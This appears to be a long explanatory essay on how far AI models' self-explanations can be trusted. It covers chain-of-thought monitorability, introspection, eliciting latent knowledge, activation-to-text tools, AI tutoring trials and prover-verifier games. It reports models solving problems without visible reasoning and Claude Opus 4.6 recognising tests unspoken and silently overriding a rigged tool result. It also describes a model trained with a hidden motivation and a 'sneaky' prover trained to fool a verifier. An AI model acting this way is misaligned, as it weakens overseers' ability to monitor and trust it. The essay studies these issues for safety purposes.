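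Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also writes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

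None of this measures faithfulness directly. A chain of thought can be accurate but leave out the important part, or contain a few inaccuracies and still reveal a serious problem. But the more a model can work out without writing, the less a reader can conclude when its chain of thought leaves out a factor. This applies particularly to easy questions, which a strong model may have answered before it started writing.

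### What models can report about themselves

A model might be able to describe its internal activity when asked. To test such a description, researchers need to know what the activity contains. One way is to add a vector that represents a known concept, then ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey showing that models can sometimes name the added concept. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes Lindsey's October 2025 study as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

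A model that can sometimes name a concept, which requires detecting one strong signal, can't necessarily explain how it reached an answer. To do that, it has to report which signals mattered and how they combined. And when an ability works only sometimes, a reader can't tell from a single answer whether it worked that time.

One kind of self-report seems to have a real basis. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name. The model's "can't answer" features seem to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport instead. Its original reply therefore depended on an internal signal that the name was unfamiliar. This account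 is incomplete, though, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to stop the model from answering a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

Newer work may help explain why some reports are more accurate than others. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out concepts partway through a model's processing. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the lens revealed a small "workspace" of concepts that the model can put into words. The model uses these concepts for some of its multi-step reasoning, while other processing is more automatic.

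Lindsey and colleagues studied a simple example of multi-step reasoning, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. A model might be able to report an intermediate step like "Texas" accurately but have no access to how it estimates a sum. That would fit the evidence, but these experiments did not test it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of the lens that recovers intermediate steps more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

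### Eliciting latent knowledge

If models don't reliably report what they know, developers could try training them to. Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained why this is difficult in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may represent internally that the diamond is gone, because it needs to track such things to predict well. A person watching the video would believe the diamond was still there.

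To find out what the system knows, the developers train a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They collect cases, have people judge the right answer in each, and adjust the reporter until its answers match theirs. This training could produce a direct translator, which finds the information in the system's activity and states it, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the evidence and states that instead.

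On every training case where people judge correctly, the two give the same answer, so these cases cannot show the developers which one they have. Cases where people judge wrongly make things worse. Let *k* be what the system knows about a case and *h* what people conclude about it. Training compares the reporter's answers with *h*, so

- training error of the direct translator = the share of cases where *k* ≠ *h*
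- training error of the human simulator = 0

If people misjudge 50 of 10,000 training cases, an accurate direct translator scores 99.5 per cent and the human simulator scores 100 per cent. Removing those 50 cases only makes their scores equal. The developers most need the direct translator when a thief uses a trick that people have never noticed, so they have no correctly labelled examples of it.

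Developers could use better judges, give them more time or let other AI systems help them. People would then get fewer cases wrong, but the same problem would remain in the cases that the improved judges still can't work out. Developers could also favour simple reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than simulating a person. This might work, but if the system represents the world very differently from people, translating could be harder. The report describes a series of proposals like these and a way that each could fail.

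The argument shows that human judgement alone doesn't guarantee a direct translator. Training might still produce one rather than a human simulator, even if developers couldn't prove it. The addition example shows at least a mild form of the same symptom. When asked about its own arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the account a person would expect, though probably because it was imitating human text rather than because it had been trained on people's judgements of its reports.

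The problem is especially serious when only a machine has made a discovery, because human raters have little to check its explanation against. A model can get high ratings by connecting its result to ideas the raters already have, whether or not it used those ideas to reach the result.

### Turning internal activity into text

Several groups have built tools that produce readable text from a model's internal activity. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this training requires cases where researchers already know the answer, for example because it was in the model's instructions. The oracle then has to apply what it learned to cases where nobody knows the answer, which raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

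Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the method uses three copies of a language model. Researchers record the activity of the first at some point in a text. They train the second to turn this activity into a written explanation, and the third to rebuild the activity from the explanation alone. If *h* is the original activity, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *h̄* the average activity over many texts, the measure of success is

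fraction explained = 1 − average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

The double bars denote the size of the difference between two lists of numbers. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and rebuilding from the explanations gives 0.15, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best explanations left about a fifth of the variation in activity unexplained.

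No human rates the explanations, so this training does not directly reward the second copy for writing what people would believe, but it doesn't reward truth either. The second and third copies could develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The third copy could still rebuild the activity almost as well, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

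An explanation might also describe the text instead of the first copy's interpretation of it, which is harder to rule out. Before the main training, the researchers taught the second copy to summarize the text that the first copy had been reading. A good summary could help rebuild the first copy's activity even if it left out that interpretation. An explanation such as "this looks like a test" might therefore report a suspicion inside the first copy or the second copy's own impression of the text.

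Developers put models in simulated situations to see whether they behave safely, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. In one evaluation of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised the test in 16 per cent of runs, although it never wrote that it suspected this. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from a coding benchmark and under 1 per cent for real conversations with users.

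Random errors are unlikely to explain these figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. If each explanation had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 5 per cent of transcripts would be counted by mistake, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. A rate below 1 per cent in real conversations implies a false-alarm chance of under about 0.02 per cent per explanation.

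Systematic errors are a bigger concern, because the test scenarios may look artificial to any reader. Signs of suspicion became less frequent when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, but a tool that merely described the text would have produced the same result. Two other experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers directly altered the model's internal representation of being tested, and the tool's measurements changed as predicted. The other used the earlier request for an odd number. The researchers took explanations of the model's activity, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to its activity had less effect. The explanations had evidently captured something that influenced the answer.

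The tool's explanations also often include false details about the text, such as a quotation that isn't there. They are right more often about the general theme than about specifics, and claims that recur at several nearby points are more reliable than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The error rate for claims about what the model believes is unknown because there is no direct way to check them.

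The researchers therefore use the explanations to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, and rigged the code tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A user would naturally have assumed that the number came from the tool, but the explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before running the code and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

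In a harder trial, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. This was a substantial improvement, but the investigator still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

By December 2026, these results had changed the goals of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's new approach includes tools that translate a network's activity into text, and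 the company already uses monitors based on them for deployed models. But Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

That is a reasonable standard for monitoring, where a tool that correctly flags some problems is better than none, even if it gets the model's steps wrong. Someone who wants a record of how a model reached a particular result needs those steps to be right.

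### What to infer from stated reasons

A reader can check a model's stated reasons like any other claims about the subject. If a model recommends a drug and gives the patient's weak kidneys as the reason, a doctor can check whether the kidney results favour that drug. The results may justify the recommendation even if the model chose the drug for some other reason.

To find out whether the model relied on the kidney results, the doctor can remove them and ask again in a new conversation. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so each version needs several runs. Suppose the model recommends the drug in 18 of 20 runs with the kidney results and in 17 of 20 without them. Then the results probably made little difference, whatever the model wrote in its explanation. If the number falls to 4 of 20, they clearly mattered. The test can miss a reason when two reasons are each sufficient,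 because removing either one alone changes nothing. To check for this, the doctor can also remove both together.

Such a test can show which facts affected an answer but not how the model combined them. Changing 36 to 37 changes the answer to the sum whether the model carries the one or combines an estimate with a last digit. Someone has to examine the model's internal computations to tell these two methods apart, and current tools succeed in only some cases.

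Readers should be more cautious about what the reasons leave out. The planted-hint tests show that a model can follow a suggestion without mentioning it, so people who want an independent opinion should not reveal which answer they favour. They can also test a specific suspicion by changing one detail, such as a brand name or a patient's sex, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A hospital can run hundreds of these comparisons on past cases before it adopts a system. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient usually doesn't have time for them, and should rely on the model's stated reasons only as far as the patient's results support them.

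## Explaining through dialogue

A doctor who doubts a model's reason for recommending a drug can ask it a follow-up question. The reply needs the same checks as the original reason, because a model that misdescribes how it reached an answer can do so again. For someone who wants to learn the subject, though, conversation has an advantage over any fixed text because the explainer can find out what the learner doesn't know. A writer has to guess, as the language models did in the circuit trial when they wrote long explanations without any information about their readers.

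The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives some idea of how large this advantage is. In it, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools studied maths on an online platform called Eedi. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, some received a ready-made hint about that mistake. Others had an online chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before it went out.

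| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the same question, second try | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Chat with LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Chatting with a human tutor instead of reading a hint added about 26 points on the repeated question but only 4.5 points on the next topic. A tutor can lead a pupil to the answer to the current question, so the results on the next topic are a better guide to learning. Because the hints already addressed the pupil's own mistake, dialogue might have a larger advantage over a text that is the same for everyone. But a chat probably takes longer than a hint, and the extra time may account for some of the gain.

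LearnLM's lead over the human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. LearnLM also had help from supervisors, who sent about three-quarters of its messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, but often had to adjust the pace. An explainer has to notice when a learner is ready to move on, as well as what they are missing. One tutor described pupils who had the right answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM was still proposing to go into more depth.

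### Choosing an example to suit the learner

Bayesian teaching is a mathematical model of how a teacher can use knowledge of the learner. The teacher works out how strongly each available example would lead the learner to the right idea, and favours those with the strongest effect. *Showing versus Doing* illustrates this with even numbers. The sets 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 both contain only even numbers, but someone who sees the first set might conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

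If *h* is the idea to teach and *d* is an example, the probability that the teacher picks *d* is

*P*(teacher picks *d* | *h*) = *P*(learner infers *h* | *d*)^α / Σ *P*(learner infers *h* | *d*′)^α

The sum covers every example *d*′ the teacher could use. The number *α* sets how strongly the teacher prefers the better examples. When *α* is 1, the teacher picks examples in proportion to how well they work, and when it is very large, the teacher always picks the best one.

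Suppose a learner has to discover whether a rule is "multiples of 2", "multiples of 4" or "multiples of 8". All three are equally likely at first, and the teacher can show the number 2, 4 or 8. A plain learner crosses out any rule the example doesn't fit and treats the rest as equally likely. The number 2 leaves only "multiples of 2". The number 4 leaves "multiples of 2" and "multiples of 4", each with a probability of 1/2. The number 8 fits all three rules, so each keeps its probability of 1/3 and the plain learner learns nothing.

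For a teacher whose rule is "multiples of 2", the three examples therefore have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6. With *α* = 1, dividing each weight by this total gives the probabilities in the first row below. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Rule to teach | Teacher shows 2 | Teacher shows 4 | Teacher shows 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 2 | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| Multiples of 4 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
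| Multiples of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A learner who knows that a teacher chose the example can get much more out of the number 8. Someone teaching "multiples of 2" would probably have shown 2, and someone teaching "multiples of 4" would probably have shown 4. The learner compares the probabilities in the last column:

*P*(multiples of 8 | shown 8) = 1 / (1 + 2/5 + 2/11) = 55/87 ≈ 0.63

The same number that gave the plain learner no information now makes the right rule 63 per cent likely, with about 25 per cent for "multiples of 4" and 11 per cent for "multiples of 2". The teacher can then allow for the learner's inference, and the learner can allow for the teacher doing so. This second round of reasoning raises the 63 per cent to about 74 per cent, and further rounds move it towards certainty. According to *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), Shafto and colleagues, who developed this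 recursive model, found that the point where it settles matches how people teach.

This extra information depends on the teacher and learner having accurate pictures of each other. Suppose the rule is "multiples of 2" and the number 8 came up at random, but the learner thinks a teacher chose it. The learner gives a wrong rule a probability of 63 per cent and the right one only 11 per cent, whereas a plain learner would have kept the right one at 33 per cent. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) raises the related concern that mistakes in teaching examples may be especially damaging when learners expect the teacher to be helpful. People who ask a language model for an explanation generally expect it to be helpful, so a carelessly chosen example could mislead them even if it is correct.

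A teacher can also be wrong about what the learner already believes. Suppose the rule is "multiples of 4", but the learner starts out 80 per cent sure of "multiples of 2" and gives "multiples of 4" and "multiples of 8" 10 per cent each. The teacher assumes the learner has no preference, shows the number 4, and expects the learner to become 50 per cent sure of the right rule. Instead, a plain learner rules out "multiples of 8" and becomes 89 per cent sure of "multiples of 2". Showing more multiples of 4 can't help, because every one is also a multiple of 2.

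*Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) describes a method in which the teacher asks the learner to guess each answer before revealing it, works out which starting beliefs best explain the guesses, and chooses the next example to suit them. Here the teacher could expose the problem just by asking whether 2 fits the rule. If guesses reflect beliefs, this learner would say yes 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the learner the teacher had imagined. Telling the learner that 2 doesn't fit eliminates "multiples of 2", and showing that 4 does fit then eliminates "multiples of 8".

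A machine that picks examples for people needs a model of how they will interpret them. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) used the method to explain an image classifier, choosing four images from about 100,000 that would best lead a simulated learner to the classifier's label for a new image. The simulated learner had the same parameters as the classifier, so the examples suited someone who sees images as the classifier does, and a person may notice quite different things in them.

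### Agentic interpretability

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should do this teaching themselves. In most interpretability research, people examine a model that does nothing to help them. A method counts as agentic interpretability if it "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process". The language model builds a mental model of the user and uses it to help the user form a better mental model of the language model.

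The definition has three parts. First, the model is proactive, so it may clarify something or suggest something to explore before the user asks. Second, the conversation runs over many turns, which lets the model correct an explanation that didn't work. Third, the user and the model each build a mental model of the other. The language model tracks what the user knows and misunderstands. It might just keep a record that the user said they had never heard of gravitational waves, or it might maintain an organised map of their knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that without this, a model has to rely on luck or explain everything at length.

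Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a language-model version of AlphaZero teaches a chess player a concept that no person has. The model finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answers questions. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw the same kind of material whatever they had misunderstood, and they had nobody to ask. AlphaZero can't hold a conversation, but language models now make discoveries themselves, and mathematicians have begun questioning them about their proofs.

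In a second example, a model trained on the entire history of a software project, including failed experiments and the developers' discussions, suggests ideas that the developers seem to have missed. In a third, "open-model surgery", researchers would switch off or amplify parts of a model while asking it to explain what had changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. Because the researchers would have made the alteration themselves, they could compare the model's account with it, which ordinary conversation doesn't allow.

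When the proposal appeared, a commenter asked how the model would form a good picture of itself. An early reply cited research on how people model one another, which could improve a model's picture of the user but doesn't answer the question. The paper largely concedes the point, stating that models don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can speak fluently without being able to state the rules of their grammar.

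Kim and colleagues propose what they call co-discovery. The person suggests a case, the model works out what it would do and how good the result would be, and they look together for a pattern that neither could have described at the start. This works well for patterns in behaviour, because the person can check a proposed pattern by running the model on new cases. It is much less convincing for the steps behind a single result, because two methods can give the same answers, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. This limitation matters less to someone who only wants to play better chess, because the lessons may work even if the model's account of its own reasoning is wrong.

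The proposal is also hard to evaluate. Kim and colleagues describe the person as "entangled" in the method, because each reply changes what the model says next. Two people will have different conversations, and so might one person who starts again with a slightly different question. Researchers therefore have no single explanation to examine or agree on, although the model could write a summary at the end for others to check. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for quick, cheap tests, but simulated learners can score very differently from real ones.

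To test whether someone has learned a machine's concept, Kim and colleagues propose asking them to predict how the machine would classify new cases. This measures only recognition, which is all the ophthalmologists in the retina study achieved. When researchers can't query the machine's concept directly, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a practical outcome instead, such as a player's chess rating, which is also closer to what most learners want.

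Kim and colleagues don't recommend agentic interpretability for catching a deceptive model, which might mislead the user, or for fully explaining how a model works. The entanglement matters less for teaching than it first seems, because researchers can randomly assign people to a tutor, let each conversation develop differently, and test everyone afterwards without the tutor. Several large trials have done this.

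### Trials of AI tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports that the same language model produced quite different results depending on its instructions. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths in one of three groups. One group had GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, another had a version of GPT-4 that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of solutions, and the third had only their textbook and notes.

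Students who used the plain chatbot earned practice grades 48 per cent higher than the textbook group's, but their grades on a later exam without AI were 17 per cent lower. The guarded tutor raised practice grades by 127 per cent, and its students did about as well on the exam as the textbook group, so the safeguards prevented most of the harm but did not clearly improve learning. Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

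Plain chatbots don't always harm learning, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the lab sessions allowed AI. Students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations (*p* = 0.068).

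How the students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most of those who used it asked for explanations, and a week later they were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of students who had no AI. The 9 per cent who mainly had it write for them were 0.24 behind. However, that group probably contained fewer than ten people. The students also chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

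Randomised comparisons are more informative here. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor and let others use it as they liked. Steering raised later test scores in four experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. It made no detectable difference in the other two, one of which used only written advice. Across 14 studies of AI and learning, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.29).

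A carefully designed AI tutor can apparently compete with good classroom teaching. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports on a trial by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues with 194 physics students. For one lesson, half the students solved problems together in class with an instructor's help, while the other half worked through a parallel lesson at home with an AI tutor. The following week they swapped. Average test scores were 4.4 after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes. The researchers described this as roughly double the learning gain, which implies a starting score of about 2.8.

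The physics tutor's developers wrote detailed instructions for each lesson. KQED reports that they gave it the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class and told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The students at home could also work at their own pace, and Contractor and Reyes point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of how long people chose to study. The trial therefore supports the combination of tutor, materials and flexible timing.

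With newer models, much less preparation may be enough. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI tutors with expert human tutors on questions like those in the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study. Each of the 2,383 participants took a test, then spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, with an AI tutor in a text chat, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors worked from two fairly simple prompts and had no access to the second test.

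AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. The human tutors' students gained 0.6 points more than the AI tutors' students, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.2 points in the humans' favour to 1.0 in the AI's. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent if the whole interval fell within about 4 points of zero, which it did. The results also met the test for equivalence on the maths questions alone, but not on the verbal ones.

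The evidence about human tutors is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The equivalence test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, probably because a few tutors taught many of the students, and other tutors might have done better or worse. The cost difference is clearer, since an hour with Gemma 4 31B, which also passed the test on its own, cost about 7 cents, while Northcutt and colleagues assumed $75 for a human tutor. The trial can't show that dialogue itself produced the gain, because no group spent the hour with a good textbook instead.

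### When learners don't talk

A tutor can't find out what students lack if the students hardly say anything. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, over two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used it during their daily remedial maths sessions, and the schools had it set to coach them rather than give answers. It raised maths scores slightly, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Practising on Khan Academy without AI has produced similar gains.

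Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and a student who types only "12" gives the tutor very little evidence about what they believe. Chalkbeat reports that many students wrote about something else or tried to get the answer out of Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that schools will need to get students to use the tutor, not just give them access to it.

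Teachers may be able to help with this. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which maths teachers were asked to build Google's Guided Learning tool into half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, and 69 per cent of the students engaged with the tool. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (*p* = 0.029), several times the gain in Tennessee. The gain may have been larger because the tool was part of the lesson, but the students, schools and tools also differed, and Google helped run the trial of its own product. An experiment that varied only the teacher's role would show whether that role affects the gain.

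### Losing skills through reliance

People who already have a skill can lose some of it if a machine does part of their work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, small growths that can become cancerous. Before their hospitals introduced AI to help detect adenomas, the doctors found at least one in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4 per cent of those they performed without AI. The study compared results before and after, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It is still worrying, because the doctors were experienced and the AI was meant to help them find more adenomas.

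Evidence from other jobs is mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test they took without it. The developers who asked the AI to explain the code it had written did better than those who left the work to it. In a study by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers wrote better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. One possible reason is that the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about the AI's drafts.

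Managers and teachers can easily miss a loss of skill, because the work looks fine as long as the AI is available. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people systematically did worse later on their own than they had with AI. An organisation that needs its staff to cope when the AI fails, or to notice when it is wrong, should have them do some of the work without it and track the results.

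### From known subjects to new discoveries

All of these trials taught things that people already knew. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The physics tutor had an instructor's notes. Even the AI tutors with minimal instructions taught school maths and vocabulary, which people have explained in writing many times. The trials are good evidence that current models can adapt known material to a learner, which would also help in teaching a discovery.

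A model that explains its own discovery lacks most of this support, including any list of common misconceptions. It could begin by asking what the learner expects in a few simple cases, as in the example with multiples, and build such a list as it teaches more people. None of these trials did anything like this, but it would be fairly easy to try with AlphaZero's concepts, by having one group of strong players talk to a tutor while another studies the same positions for the same time.

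### What developers tell their assistants

AI companies have written some of these lessons into the instructions for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, gives the example of a maths tutor that a developer has set up to give hints. When a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model is supposed to keep guiding the student. In July 2025 OpenAI also added a study mode to ChatGPT, which uses questions, hints and knowledge checks instead of giving immediate answers. Students can switch it off at any time, so it mainly helps those who want to learn.

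The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and then Claude can just write it. But if the person has mentioned wanting to improve their own skills, Claude should take that into account.

This is a sensible rule, since an assistant that turned every request into a lesson would be exhausting. But people can judge how much to rely on AI only if they know how it affects their learning, and often they don't. The Turkish students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 points, when the real effect was 3.9. To respect a learner's considered wishes, an assistant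 could offer them a short problem to solve alone, so they can see how they do before deciding how much help they want.

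## Spotting explanations that convince without teaching

People misjudge how well they understand things even when no AI is involved. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later calculation from two of the studies.

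People tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people who try to recall a capital find out at once whether they know it, but people who can picture a zip closing may mistake that for knowing how the teeth lock together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people replace the hard question of how a device works with the easier question of how to use it.

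Experts can have this illusion too. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not how well they could explain everyday topics such as wifi. Experts therefore have particular reason to be careful when reading a machine's explanation of a result in their own field.

Trying to explain something lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, but the lower rating doesn't show what they failed to understand. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zip works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Second ratings are often lower than first ones anyway, so two of the three experiments included a group that copied out a text instead of explaining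 anything. An examiner who wants to locate a gap has to read the learner's explanation, not just ask how confident the learner feels afterward.

AI probably makes these misjudgements more common. People judge their learning partly by how easy the material is to process, and language models write text that is easy to read. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* points out that learners seem especially prone to overestimate themselves when someone explains things to them. People may also feel they know something because they can look it up, and looking things up is easiest with an AI that answers instantly.

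### Agreeing with an AI that is wrong

An explanation can win people's agreement without helping them judge whether the answer is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Some decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI suggested an answer each time.

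Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have looked like an improvement. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84 per cent on their reviews and 65 per cent on their logic questions.

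On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. The explanations still had an effect. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out:

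change in accuracy = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

Here *a* is the share of cases where the AI is right, *g* is what people gain when it is right, and *l* is what they lose when it is wrong. With *a* = 0.84, a gain of 2 points cancels a loss of 10.5 points. An evaluator who reports only the average could call an explanation harmless even though it made people much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

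The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explanations of its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who learned to distrust the AI. If so, people resist a bad explanation best when they can see the right answer, which they usually can't do when only a machine has made the discovery.

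The logic questions also show that people can find an explanation helpful without answering more accurately. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, so that the AI could always give a reason. In one version, the AI also argued for its second choice when it was unsure. Of the people who saw this version, 63 per cent found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was no more accurate (*p* = 0.87).

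These experiments did not test people without the AI's help, and the AI could not write its own arguments for the logic questions. Current language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so it matters what their training rewards.

### What training rewards

OpenAI's experiments with prover-verifier games show that training can make a model's solutions harder or easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

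The team then gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, without paper or a calculator. The team collected 15,983 judgements on solutions from several versions of the model. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those from a less trained version.

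To keep the solutions readable, the team trained the model against a weaker checker, in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. In the main experiment its original training had used about a thousandth of the large model's computing power.
2. The large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
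3. The new solutions went into the verifier's training examples, so a trick that had fooled it once was less likely to work again.

Let *V*′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with the solution itself included in the average. The most successful reward was

- *V*′, if *V*′ is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
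- −*V*′, if *V*′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if *V*′ is zero or below

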